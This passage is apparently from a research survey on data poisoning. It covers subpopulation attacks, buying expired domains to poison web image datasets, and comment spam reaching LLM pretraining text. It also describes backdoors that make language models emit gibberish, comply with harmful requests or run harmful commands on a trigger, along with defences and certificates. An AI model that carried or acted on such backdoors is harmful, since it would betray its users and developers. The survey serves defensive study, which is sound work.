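In one test on CIFAR-10, Jagielski and colleagues dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the victim's architecture. The attacker built the clusters from ResNet-50 features, while the victim fine-tuned VGG-16. The table shows the average target damage, in percentage points, for the five worst-hit groups.

| Network used to find the clusters | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
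| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16, same as the victim | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 15.9 | 15.7 | 16.1 |

In both cases the poison was ordinary images with wrong labels, which an attacker can make without a neural network, so the architecture mattered only for choosing the group. ResNet-50 probably groups images that VGG-16 represents as less alike, so VGG-16 is less likely to extend the wrong label from the poisoned images to the rest of the cluster.

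That doesn't explain why more poison made no difference with the ResNet-50 clusters, even though doubling it from $\alpha = 0.5$ to $\alpha = 1$ doubled the damage with the VGG-16 clusters. The damage was also strangely similar across groups, with the worst-hit group losing less than one point more than the average of the ten worst. Jagielski and colleagues don't explain either result.

They conclude that knowing the architecture is helpful but not necessary. This seems right if 16 points of damage is enough for the attacker, though they tested only one pair of networks. FeatureMatch, which defines the group by annotations, doesn't need a network, and it caused about 19 points of damage on other datasets at $\alpha = 2$. A wrong guess about the architecture can hurt targeted attacks just as badly. In tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues, the convex polytope attack usually failed when the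 attacker didn't know the architecture.

### Getting poison into web-scale datasets

This access helps an attacker only if the poison reaches the training set, and most papers assume that it does. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied whether an outsider could ensure that the poison gets in.

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and republishing the images would be expensive and legally risky. Developers download the images themselves, sometimes years after someone compiled the list. By then, some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one controls what later downloaders receive from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated how much of each dataset an attacker could control in this way for $1,000. The shares below are minimums, and the last column converts them into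 numbers of images.

| Dataset | Year | Images listed | Share for $1,000 | Number of images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 0.61% | 610 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 0.10% | 747,000 |

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, so an attacker with $1,000 can buy control of a larger share of their images, but usually far fewer images in total. New datasets are vulnerable too, because domains can expire during collection. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and when Carlini and colleagues checked it on the day of its release, they could have bought control of 0.1% of it for less than $1,000. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for $60.

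The buyer of a domain can change the images but not the captions, which are part of the published list. An image that doesn't match its caption works much like a wrong label, and nobody can check hundreds of millions of captions by hand. Attackers therefore often don't need a clean-label attack on web data.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether control of the images was enough by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset. They then trained a model that learns to match images with captions. The attack made the model give a chosen image the wrong label 60% of the time. In a second test, also with 1,000 images, they made a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsuitable more than 90% of the time. Both attacks were targeted, and both used only images from domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total.

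Carlini and colleagues also bought some expired domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack. In one dataset, only one domain had both changed owners and begun to serve different images, but its new owner was a reseller showing adverts.

Six of the datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, which let a downloader check that an image hasn't changed. Discarding every image that fails the check can remove a lot of usable data. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. Most of the rest had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing.

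Text datasets often include copies of Wikipedia, which it publishes on a fixed schedule. If someone vandalises an article just before Wikipedia copies it, the damage stays in the copy even if a volunteer repairs the article minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, and between 0.95% and 25.3% in other languages. They made no edits themselves, and they don't expect a real attacker to reach these figures, because Wikipedia can limit rapid editing and block offenders.

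Wikipedia is also a tiny part of some recent datasets. It supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a dataset for training language models, according to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Most of the rest comes from ordinary web pages. Graf and colleagues therefore estimated how likely it is that a comment posted under a random page would end up in the training data:

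$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

The first number is the share of about 182,000 sampled pages that had comments. The second is the share of comments that survived when software extracted the text, and the third is the share of those pages that passed the usual language and quality filters. The result is about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the dataset would have to comment on roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting.

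The true number of pages is probably higher. The researchers inserted comments into stored copies of pages instead of posting them, and the estimate treats every comment section as open to the attacker. They also tried the same calculation for adverts, but adverts were useless for poisoning because their content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers collect.

### Poisoning through users' devices

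In federated learning, an attacker can corrupt the data on some users' devices or, with deeper access, alter the model updates the devices send to the server. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compares the assumptions researchers make about such attacks with the systems companies run.

Earlier papers on indiscriminate attacks assumed that the attacker controls 20% to 50% of the participants. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, uses federated learning to predict the next word and has about a billion installations, so controlling even 25% of them would mean controlling about 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues used surveys and discussions with experts to set more realistic limits of 0.1% of devices for an attacker who can change only the data, and 0.01% for one who breaks into the devices and alters their updates. The table shows the model's accuracy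 in per cent when the server averages all the updates, with no defence.

| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data on 0.1% of devices | Altered updates from 0.01% of devices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Poisoned data lowered the model's accuracy by at most 2 points. Altered updates did more harm with a tenth as many devices, because the attacker could send updates that no real data would produce. With standard defences, attacks of either kind from 1% of devices lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in most tests. Data poisoning had no effect in systems that link a few dozen organisations, such as banks or hospitals.

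Even with a limit of 0.1% of devices, the poisoned devices could hold about 9% of all training examples, because Shejwalkar and colleagues let each one hold up to 100 times as much data as the average honest device. This makes the small losses more impressive and explains why capping the data from each device was an effective defence.

The limits are judgements that assume the company can keep out fake accounts. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google. The experiments covered only indiscriminate attacks, so they don't show what an attacker with 0.1% of devices could do to a single input or a small group.

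### Documents or percentages

Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of a language model's training text, such as 0.1%. In 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

The researchers planted a fault meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally the rest of the time. They trained 72 models, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents each. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. They measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher for less predictable text. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled text, and by the end of training the rise was more than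 200.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the pieces of words that a language model reads. This was 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. If the attack had needed the same percentage for both, poisoning the larger model would have taken about 5,400 documents. Supplying 0.1% of that model's training text would have taken about 155,000.

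An attack's feasibility depends heavily on whether it needs a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed percentage of the training data. At the rate Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to comment on about 190,000 pages to poison 250 documents, and on more than 100 million to poison 155,000. A larger dataset protects the model only if the required percentage is fixed, because the attacker then has to produce more poison. If the required number is fixed, collecting more of the web gives the attacker more places to put the same few documents.

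The same pattern held for other backdoors. The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 similar runs on a model that can call software tools. The backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, but it often worked with about 1,000 or more. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold in these runs, though, so they are weaker evidence that this amount doesn't matter.

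The number 250 applies to a simple fault in a model that has just finished pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The 2025 team didn't test whether the fault would survive the later stages that turn the model into an assistant. Some developers have a language model rewrite their training text. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the kind of gibberish used in the attack but preserved about two thirds of the false claims they had planted.

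A more complicated fault seems to need much more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent run a harmful command on the user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, or about 500,000 documents, and then trained the models as agents on clean data. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the largest model (4 billion parameters) ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 10.5% of test requests. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as in the 2025 study, the figure was 1.4%. The clean training that followed, rather than the harder task, may explain some of the difference from that study.

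The attack worked far better when the trigger was a certain kind of file path that can occur in a user's normal requests. With 32 attempts per request, the largest model ran the command at least once on 92.7% of requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest, which had 600 million parameters. On a single attempt, the largest model's rate was about 51%. Hu and colleagues call this a backdoor, but it is also a subpopulation attack on requests that mention such a path, because the attacker doesn't have to alter any input. It worked equally well on paths that weren't in the poisoned data.

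Larger models can retain less of the effect of poisoning than smaller ones. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, then fine-tuned them on clean data. About 40% of the bias remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in one with 709 million.

The evidence is mixed on whether the success of a targeted attack depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their percentage of the training set. In *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), the success of attacks on models that match images with text levelled off at 35 poisoned examples per target. But in the tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues, the convex polytope attack became much less successful on a larger training set, even though the number of poisoned images grew in proportion.

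The percentage matters more for indiscriminate damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with different shares of randomly corrupted text, using larger shares than most backdoor studies. They measured $\Delta$, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, and found that it roughly followed a power law:

$$\Delta \approx C\,\epsilon^{a}$$

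Here $\epsilon$ is the poisoned share of the training text, and $C$ and $a$ are constants fitted to the results. In a simple smooth model, $a$ would be 2, because a little poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to $\epsilon$, and near its minimum the clean loss rises with the square of that distance. The fitted values of $a$ weren't whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training length. Halder and colleagues suggest that rare but informative examples in the data are the reason.

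Twenty times as much clean data would cut the damage from a fixed number of poisoned documents to a twentieth if $a$ were 1, and to a four-hundredth if $a$ were 2. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore has to add more poison as the dataset grows. However, these experiments used random corruption, and carefully designed poison might do more harm.

The size of the group also matters for a subpopulation attack. The 41,000 images that $60 would have bought in LAION-400M are only 0.01% of that dataset, but they would outnumber a group of 20,000 images by two to one. However, the attacker could use only the images with suitable captions, which might be a small fraction of the 41,000.

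## How well each kind of attack escapes detection

Papers often describe a poisoning attack as stealthy, which can mean at least three things. The poisoned examples may look normal to someone who inspects the data, the trained model may score about as well as expected on test data, or the attack may work on unaltered inputs, so that the inputs look normal when the model fails.

| Goal | Poisoned examples look normal | Overall accuracy holds up | Test inputs need no alteration |
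| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indiscriminate | Depends on the attack | No, since lowering it is the goal | Yes |
| Targeted, clean-label | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Backdoor | Often not (a trigger, and often a wrong label) | Yes | No |
| Subpopulation, label flipping | The inputs do, the labels don't | Mostly, with a small drop | Yes |

Jagielski and colleagues call their subpopulation attacks "extremely stealthy" because the poison is a small part of the dataset, its inputs are ordinary and the attacker doesn't have to alter anything at test time. But the attack fails if the developer's own staff label the images, because the poison then becomes extra, correctly labeled training data. Labeling by staff doesn't stop clean-label poison, which already has correct labels.

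A spot check is less reliable. In the attack on the fine-tuned VGG-16, about 181 of 25,181 training images were poisoned, so a checker who looked at 100 random images would have an even chance of seeing at least one. A single poisoned image would look like an annotator's mistake. To suspect an attack, the checker would have to find several and notice that they belonged to the same group.

Automatic checks can still catch clean-label poison. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a nearest-neighbour defence against feature collisions and the convex polytope attack. The defence compares each image's label with the labels of the images with the most similar features. If a photo labelled "dog" has the features of a fish, most of its neighbours are labelled "fish", and the defence can detect the mismatch.

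### What overall accuracy reveals

A targeted attack that changes one answer in a test set of 10,000 lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, if the target is in the test set. A subpopulation attack lowers accuracy by the sum of target and collateral damage, each weighted by its share of inputs.

In the experiment on the small CIFAR-10 network, the five worst-hit groups averaged 121 of 25,000 training images, or about 0.5%. For a group that small, target damage of 33 points lowers overall accuracy by only 0.16 points. Collateral damage of 1.4 points lowers it by 1.39 points, because it affects the other 99.5% of inputs. An attacker who wants to avoid a noticeable drop in overall accuracy therefore has to limit collateral damage and can almost ignore target damage.

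The table repeats this calculation for the other image and text models, using the average damage for the five worst-hit groups at $\alpha = 1$.

| Data and model | Group's share (%) | Points lost inside the group | Points lost outside it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 0.48 | 0.16 | 1.39 | 1.55 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 1.29 | 1.74 |
| UTKFace, last layer | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
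| UTKFace, all layers | 0.54 | 0.21 | 2.88 | 3.09 |
| IMDB, last block | 1.37 | 0.04 | −0.29 | −0.25 |
| IMDB, all blocks | 1.09 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

With 10,000 test images and accuracy near 80%, sampling error is about 0.4 points, so a drop of 1.55 points is probably more than noise. But the developer can only notice a drop by comparing the model with a clean one. If the model is the first one trained on new data, an accuracy of 78.8% instead of 80.3% could just as well result from slightly worse training settings.

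Accuracy within the targeted group reveals the attack far better than overall accuracy does. A group that makes up 0.48% of inputs has about 48 members in a test set of 10,000. Sampling error is then about 7 points, and the attack lowers the group's accuracy by 33 points. This check works only if the test labels are right. If the developer sets aside part of the collected data for testing, some of the poison ends up there too, and predictions that match the attacker's label are counted as correct.

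### Removing outliers

Most defences against indiscriminate attacks delete suspicious training examples. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) examines how much damage any attack could do to a developer who deletes outliers and then trains a linear classifier. It combines two filters. The sphere filter deletes points too far from the centre of their class. The slab filter does the same but measures distance only along the line between the two class centres.

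Let $F$ be the set of points that pass both filters, $L_c(\theta)$ the average loss of a model $\theta$ on the clean data, and $\epsilon$ the poisoning budget as a share of the clean training set. For any model $\theta$, the victim's loss on clean data is at most

$$L_c(\theta) + \epsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

by the argument that Suya and colleagues later used with the clean model as $\theta$. Steinhardt and colleagues instead search for the $\theta$ that gives the lowest limit. Their algorithm finds the point in $F$ with the highest loss under the current model, adjusts the model to reduce the combined loss, and repeats. The points it finds along the way also form an attack, so a single run gives both a limit on the damage and an attack that may come close to it.

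The limit assumes that training loss is close to test loss and that the filters don't delete clean examples that matter. It also requires a convex loss, so it doesn't cover deep networks.

With filters that used the true class centres, no tested attack raised the error of a linear SVM above 4% on the digits 1 and 7 or on the dog-and-fish images, even with 30% poison. The certified limits were 7% and 10%. On IMDB film reviews, however, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. This model was also a linear SVM, trained on which of 89,527 words each review contained, so the result is not evidence about networks such as BERT. Because so many of those words were irrelevant, the attacker had many ways to make poison that passed the filters.

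A real developer has to estimate the class centres from data that may contain poison. Suppose a class has its centre at −1 and the filter deletes points more than 4 away from the centre. Poison can go no further than +3 if the filter uses the true centre. If it uses the observed mean, the poison shifts that mean towards itself and the limit becomes $-1 + 4(1+\epsilon)$, which is 3.12 with 3% poison and 4.2 with 30%. With many features, the poison can also rotate the slab. On the digits, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify resistance with up to 5% poison, but with 30% their attack raised the error to 40%.

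They recommend using the certificate to compare defences at the design stage, because computing it requires clean data that a developer under attack wouldn't have. Their results also apply only to this type of filter. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) showed that coordinated poisoned points can get past a broad range of outlier filters for linear models, because each point can look normal on its own.

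*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that filters like these assume poison lies far from the clean data. A label-flipped subpopulation attack breaks this assumption because its inputs are real members of the group. Only the combination of input and label is unusual, so a filter that ignores the label cannot find the poison.

### TRIM and SEVER

TRIM, which Jagielski and colleagues designed for linear regression in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, looks for examples that the model fits badly. The developer has to supply an estimate of the number of clean examples, $n$:

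1. Fit a model to $n$ randomly chosen examples.
2. Compute the error of this model on every example, including those left out.
3. Keep the $n$ examples with the smallest errors and fit a new model to them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops changing.

In most of their experiments, this brought the mean squared error to within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data.

TRIM also has a guarantee, which is easiest to prove for ordinary least squares. Suppose there are $m = \epsilon n$ poisoned examples, and that TRIM finds the best possible choice of $n$ examples and model. Keeping exactly the clean examples is one option, so the total squared error on the kept examples is at most $n$ times the clean model's mean squared error. At most $m$ of the kept examples are poisoned, so at least $n-m$ of them are clean. The average squared error on those is therefore at most

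$$\frac{n}{n-m} = \frac{1}{1-\epsilon}$$

times the clean model's. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the factor is 1.25. The actual algorithm may stop at a local optimum, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

This guarantee leaves out as many clean examples as there are poisoned ones. That hardly matters against an indiscriminate attack with a small budget. But in a subpopulation attack at $\alpha = 1$, the number of poisoned examples equals the size of the group, so the examples left out could be the whole group.

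SEVER, by Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, uses gradients instead of errors. Poison can shift a model a long way only if its gradients are large and point in a consistent direction, and such gradients stretch the whole cloud of gradients in that direction. SEVER trains a model, computes the gradient $g_i$ of the loss on each example, and finds the direction $v$ in which the gradients vary most. Each example then gets the score

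$$\tau_i = \left((g_i - \bar{g})\cdot v\right)^2$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the average gradient. SEVER deletes examples with high scores, retrains, and continues until the gradients no longer vary too much in any direction.

If the clean gradients have a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, then with probability at least 90% SEVER returns a model whose true average gradient is at most of order $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon}$, plus a term for how precisely the learner optimises. Here $\epsilon$ is the corrupted share of the whole training set. This bound doesn't grow with the number of parameters, whereas most simpler methods get worse as models get larger. For non-convex models, it guarantees only that training has nearly settled, which can also happen at a bad model.

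Diakonikolas and colleagues included the attacks of Koh and colleagues in their tests of SEVER. On Enron spam with 1% poison, error was about 7% with SEVER and 13.4% to 20.5% with other outlier filters. SEVER did best of the defences they tried, but the attack still more than doubled the error from 3% without poison. SEVER's guarantee covers average performance over all the data, and a model can do well on average while getting a group that makes up 0.5% of the data entirely wrong.

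### Defences that inspect the network's features

Backdoor defences look more promising against subpopulation attacks, because they search for a small set of mislabelled examples inside a class. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that a network classifies a clean image as a speed-limit sign because of its shape and print, but classifies a poisoned stop sign as one because of the trigger. The two images should therefore produce different activations in the last hidden layer.

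Their method trains a network on the suspect data, takes these activations for all examples in a class, and splits them into two clusters with k-means. In their tests, the poison ended up in a separate cluster more than 99% of the time. But k-means returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison, so the developer has to decide if either one is suspicious. An unusually small cluster is one sign, since unpoisoned classes tended to split roughly evenly. Another check, which takes more computation, is to retrain without the cluster and see how the new model classifies the removed examples. If it classifies most of the images labeled "speed limit" as stop signs, they are probably poison. The method also has trouble with subtle triggers. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 leaves poisoned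 and clean features too similar to separate.

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) scored training examples as SEVER does, but used the network's features instead of its gradients and handled each class separately. They deleted the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times the maximum number of poisoned examples they expected, and retrained. On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images, or 5% of a class, were enough to install a backdoor that worked about 90% of the time. The deletion often removed all the poisoned images, and the error on images with the trigger fell to within 1% of a clean model's. The method is still used, for instance in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies it to models of program code.

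Tran and colleagues proved that this works if the average features of clean and poisoned examples, $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$, are far enough apart:

$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class and $\sigma^2$ is an upper bound on the variance of the features in any direction. At 5% poison, the two averages have to be about 11 standard deviations apart. The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, but the required distance grows as the poisoned share shrinks. A trigger helps the defender because training amplifies any feature that predicts the label so well, but subpopulation attacks don't use one.

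### Tests against subpopulation attacks

Jagielski and colleagues tried all four defences in 2021. They gave TRIM and SEVER the exact number of poisoned examples, which a real developer wouldn't know, but limited both to five rounds because training was slow. The table shows target damage, in percentage points, for four badly hit groups at $\alpha = 2$ in the UTKFace model with only its last layer trained.

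| Group | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 | 18 |

TRIM completely protected the worst-hit group but gave the fourth no protection. Its results were just as uneven with less poison ($\alpha = 0.5$), when it cut the damage to one group from 16 points to 1 but left another with 12 points of damage.

Jagielski and colleagues rightly conclude that the defences are unreliable, but the averages are better than this suggests. Across the four groups, TRIM reduced average damage from 13 points to 2 at $\alpha = 0.5$, from 19 to 14 at $\alpha = 1$ and from 33 to 12 at $\alpha = 2$. SEVER reduced it to 5, 9 and 18. Some of this improvement may be luck, because the researchers chose the groups that had suffered most without a defence, which would probably suffer less in any new training run. On IMDB, TRIM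 made no difference to the smaller model and reduced damage to the larger one by only about 8%.

They tested the backdoor defences on one group in each of two models, the worst-hit group in each case.

| Model and defence | Poison found (%) | Training data deleted (%) | Target damage before | Target damage after | Collateral damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UTKFace, activation clustering | 100 | 25.7 | 22.2 | 18.8 | 3.8 |
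| UTKFace, spectral signatures | 45.0 | 15 | 22.2 | 29.0 | 1.5 |
| IMDB, activation clustering | 44.7 | 31.1 | 50.6 | 47.7 | 1.3 |
| IMDB, spectral signatures | 13.3 | 15 | 50.6 | 51.7 | 0.6 |

On UTKFace, activation clustering removed all of the roughly 40 poisoned photos, but it deleted about 1,800 photos in total, a quarter of the data. Accuracy on the attacked subpopulation barely improved, because losing that much data lowered it nearly as much as the attack had.

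Spectral signatures did no better than random deletion on IMDB. They found 13.3% of the poison by deleting 15% of the data, and deleting 15% at random would find 15% of the poison on average. On UTKFace, they found three times as much poison as random deletion would. Classes of faces or reviews contain many natural groups, and a method that looks for any distinct cluster or direction may pick out one of those instead of the poison.

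### How TRIM can delete the genuine examples

TRIM can also make an attack worse. Jagielski and colleagues show this with logistic regression on three groups of 20 points. They add 30 wrongly labelled points to one group. A model flexible enough to fit that group separately would give each of its points a 40% probability (20 out of 50) of having the genuine label. The cross-entropy loss is $-\ln 0.4$, or 0.92, on a genuine point and $-\ln 0.6$, or 0.51, on a poisoned one. TRIM deletes the points with the highest loss, so it deletes the genuine ones first. The next model is then trained on only false labels in this group and gives them a higher probability.

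With 10 poisoned points instead of 30, the losses are 0.41 on the genuine points and 1.10 on the poisoned ones, so TRIM deletes the poisoned ones. For a model this flexible, TRIM keeps the points with whichever label has the majority in the group. The UTKFace model was less flexible, since only its linear last layer was trained. Correctly labelled faces outside the group may have kept the loss low on the genuine examples inside it, which would explain how TRIM could succeed even when poisoned examples outnumbered them two to one.

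### The impossibility theorem

The same majority problem lies behind the theorem by Jagielski and colleagues about locally dependent learners, which give each group the most common label among its own training examples. The theorem assumes that there are two classes, that the $k$ groups don't overlap, and that the learner knows which group each input belongs to. The proof is short:

1. The smallest group has some number $m$ of the $n$ training examples, which is at most the average of $n/k$.
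2. The attacker adds a copy of each member of the smallest group with the opposite label. The group now has exactly $m$ examples with each label.
3. If all the genuine labels had been the other way round and the attacker had flipped those, the dataset would be identical. No rule that uses only these labels can tell which half is genuine.
4. One more false label breaks the tie, and the learner gives the whole group the attacker's label.

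The published theorem allows the attacker at most $n/k$ examples, which can be one too few if all the group's genuine labels agree.

Groups usually differ in size, so the smallest often has far fewer than $n/k$ members. If the smallest group makes up a share $w$ of the distribution, an attack of fewer than $2wn$ examples is enough with probability at least $1 - e^{-wn/2}$. For 1,000 examples in five groups, where the smallest group has a share of 1%, the $n/k$ limit is 200 poisoned examples. The $2wn$ limit is 20, and it holds with probability above 99%.

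The impossibility theorem is narrower than its name suggests. It rules out a defence only for a group in which poison has caught up with the genuine data, though this takes little poison when a dataset contains many small groups. As long as genuine labels are in the majority in every group, the learner resists the attack without any further defence. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, mixture models and linear models with more parameters than examples behave in this local way, but for neural networks this is a conjecture.

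Jagielski and colleagues identify two limits of the theorem. First, a real learner may not decide group by group, and their own attacks never flipped a whole group. Second, the theorem covers only automatic defences. People could collect a varied validation set, check its labels, and record which group each example belongs to. The attack on the small CIFAR-10 network would then be clearly visible as a 33-point loss in one group. But this takes careful work, and the developer has to know which groups an attacker might choose. That is harder with ClusterMatch, whose clusters may not match any category a person would think to annotate.

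### Certified predictions

More recent work tries to guarantee individual predictions. The leading method for images, deep partition aggregation, dates from 2021. The developer divides the training set into $k$ parts using a fixed rule, trains a separate classifier on each part, and lets them vote. Each poisoned example lies in one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning label has $N_1$ votes and the runner-up $N_2$, the prediction can't change as long as the number of poisoned examples is at most

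$$\left\lfloor \frac{N_1 - N_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

apart from a small correction for ties. With 600 votes for "frog" and 250 for "cat", 174 poisoned examples can't change the answer, however cleverly the attacker chooses them.

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a CIFAR-10 result in which this method, with 1,000 parts, gives half of the test images a correct prediction that provably survives 392 label flips. The figure is for changed labels on existing images, so it doesn't directly cover an attacker who adds new images. The other half of the test images have no such guarantee, and a small group could lie entirely in that half.

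Rare groups are a problem for this method. If a group has 250 members in the training set, at least 750 of the 1,000 classifiers never see one, so they can learn neither the attacker's label from poisoned examples nor the right label from genuine ones. Gosch and colleagues found the same trade-off in graph data, such as networks of scientific papers, where few items have labels. On one such dataset, dividing the labels into 80 parts cut accuracy from about 79% to about 40%. They obtained useful certificates against false labels and altered links by having each classifier generate extra labels and links for its own part.

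The voting certificate is also pessimistic, because it assumes that a single flipped label can change a classifier's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many flips it would take to change each classifier's vote, then finds the fewest flips that would change the overall result. If ten classifiers vote eight to two, the old method certifies at most three flips, but if changing any one vote takes 50 flips, the attacker needs at least 150. On CIFAR-10, the new method with the training data split into 10 parts certified up to 26.5% more flips for the median test image than the old method did with 1,000 parts. Fewer parts mean more data for each classifier, which should help rare groups. However, the exact calculation applies only to label flips and to infinitely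 wide networks, which are mathematically equivalent to a kernel method.

Other certificates cover ordinary training without a vote. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) can also handle backdoors, which partitioning can't. Such methods calculate a range that must contain the model's parameters after each training step, whatever the attacker does within the budget. These ranges can grow so wide that the guarantee becomes useless.

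Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, avoid this by writing the attack, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Solving it gives the worst possible attack and an exact limit on the damage. So far this is practical only for small linear models, and each result holds for one random seed and one order of the training data. But the damage can be the error on any set of test inputs, so a developer could choose inputs from one group and certify the error on them. Extending that limit to unseen members of the group would take a further statistical argument.

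## Do real attackers want either extreme?

In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose and colleagues call indiscriminate and targeted poisoning "extreme" goals and the subpopulation goal "more realistic", but they don't argue for this in their introduction. Jagielski and colleagues, whose work they build on, give reasons. They write that an indiscriminate attacker needs a large share of the training data, such as 10% or 20%, and is easier to detect. They add that a targeted attacker has to know the exact input in advance, which is "not always realistic", and changes only one or a few of the model's answers.

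These reasons are mostly about what attackers can do, and an attacker may want something difficult. What is difficult also changes, and by 2023 Lu and colleagues could do serious damage to a neural network with only 3% poison. An argument about what attackers want needs premises about what they gain:

1. A general loss of accuracy gains an attacker little, and a developer who notices it will retrain the model.
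2. Attackers seldom know the exact input they want misclassified, and a single error is worth little.
3. Real attackers care about groups of inputs, such as a family of malware, a brand or a class of loan applicants.

### Sabotage and protest

The first premise is plausible for an attacker who needs the model to stay in use. A fraudster gains nothing if a bank's model becomes so bad that the bank goes back to checking applications by hand. But some attackers want to harm the developer or the technology itself.

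One group of them went public in January 2026 with a project called Poison Fountain. According to Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, the group calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species on its website and says, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Website owners can hide the project's links to poisoned data in their pages so that AI companies' crawlers collect the data. An unnamed member told *The Register* that the data is code with logic errors and other bugs, and that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies.

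Nobody appears to have measured whether Poison Fountain has affected any model. Landymore notes that website owners may not adopt it widely and that AI companies may be able to filter it out. Halder and colleagues found that general damage depends on the poisoned share of the training text, so a few hundred pages of bad code would probably achieve little.

The choice of poison can also affect how widely the damage spreads. A model that learned from buggy code might write worse programs but answer history questions as well as before. Poison Fountain's organisers want to damage the whole model, but their method looks more like a subpopulation attack on programming requests.

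A saboteur who forces a developer to retrain a large language model has already caused harm, because training is expensive. The developer could avoid much of that cost by returning to an earlier model, but would still have to find the poison before training on the same data again.

Artists and other data owners have a milder version of the same motive. People who post unlearnable photos want a model trained on them to fail, and they don't mind if the developer notices. They may even want this, if it persuades the developer to stop using their work.

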